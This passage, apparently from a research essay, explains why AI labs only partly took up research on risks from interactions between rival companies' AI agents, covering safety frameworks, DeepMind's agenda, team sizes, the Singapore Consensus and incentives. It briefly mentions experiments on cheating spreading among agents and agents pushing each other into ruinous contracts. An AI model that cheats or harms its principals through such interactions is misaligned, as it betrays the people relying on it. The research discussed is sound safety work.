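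The companies' safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards for dangerous models, reflect the framing less. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI defined danger levels by what a model could do, such as help to make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. None set a threshold for harm from interactions between several companies' agents. Two rival companies could each pass every test in their own frameworks without anyone having tested their agents together.

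Google DeepMind's main public agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, names four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It explicitly limits itself to the first two. Structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, when changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. This category is close to Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process. The company left structural risks to others, including its own researchers outside the core safety teams.

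The laboratories' team structures show the same preference. Arb Research lists 13 teams with safety-related work at Anthropic and 7 at Google DeepMind, covering subjects such as interpretability, oversight, control and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). None is named for interactions between different parties' agents, though Anthropic's Societal Impacts team comes fairly close. Safety staff of all kinds make up less than 5% of employees at each of the five American developers, which also limits how many people could work on a new subject.

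Guidance from outside the laboratories has begun to change. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. One of the report's ten principles is "Multi-Agent Stability", which it lists under testing and deployment, next to resistance to attacks. Two others, traceable identity and auditability, would help establish whose agent did what. The principles do not oblige any company to run tests, but the steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, so the subject has at least reached people the companies listen to.

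### Why the uptake was partial

Disagreement on the merits is part of the explanation. Christiano, Kosoy and Shulman read Critch's argument closely and concluded that aligning each system to its user would prevent most of the danger. DeepMind's 2022 review then recorded their objection as the main weakness of his scenario. A research manager who accepted the objection had a good reason to hire for interpretability rather than for work on multi-system delegation.

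But if this were the main cause, theoretical work on aligning a single system should have flourished, and it did not. Kosoy's own programme has fewer people than almost any multi-agent area. The dispute also changed little between 2021 and 2025, so it cannot explain why interest in groups of agents rose towards the end of that period.

The lack of clear experiments explains more of the framing's limited uptake. DeepMind's team judged threat models by how well they helped researchers choose projects. It praised Richard Ngo's account for describing a specific deep learning system that experiments could address. It did not praise the Production Web in this way, a scenario driven mainly by competitive pressure across an economy. ARCHES also did little to supply experiments. Critch and Krueger devote about 25 pages to research for one person and one system, but the last of their multi/multi directions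 begins only six pages into the multi/multi chapter.

Groups are also harder to test. If five companies each offer one model, a tester examining the models separately has only five to cover. But if customers can form teams of ten agents from any mixture of the five, there are 1,001 possible teams, even ignoring which agent has which role. When rival owners also give their agents different instructions, nobody can test more than a tiny sample of the combinations. A researcher who wants a publishable result in six months will usually prefer to study a single model.

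Commercial incentives also favor work on how well an assistant understands its user. Users notice when an assistant misunderstands them, and the company that fixes this gains customers. But if a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent, built on different companies' models, drive each other into a ruinous contract, each developer can say its model followed instructions, and neither could have fixed the problem alone. Critch had pointed to the same gap in the law. It makes sense that charities, a British government agency and one laboratory with a long history in multi-agent research pay for much of the work on such interactions.

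Some incentives favor research on delegation to many AI systems. A company that sells teams of agents needs the members of each team to work together, and a customer will blame the company when they don't. This encourages research on single/multi delegation, in which one customer owns the whole team, but does little to encourage research on agents with rival owners.

The arrival of language-model agents best explains why interest grew when it did. In 2020, researchers who wanted to study a society of AI systems usually had to train simple agents in a simulated world, and sceptics could doubt that the results applied to anything people would use. By 2025, they could give a task to a few hundred copies of a commercial model and observe the results. Arb Research summarises the case for the new theoretical work by saying that strategic AI agents may first emerge among many other AI systems, or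 may already be doing so. Its list of results includes *Moloch's Bargain*, and the experiments on shared reserves, imitation and the spread of cheating followed in 2026.

This growth covers only some of what Critch and Krueger had in mind. In those 2026 experiments, one research team wrote the instructions for every agent and simulated any rival owners. Real principals keep secrets, change their minds, and can refuse to take part. An experiment that included them would need at least two competing companies or governments to let their agents interact and allow outsiders to publish what went wrong.
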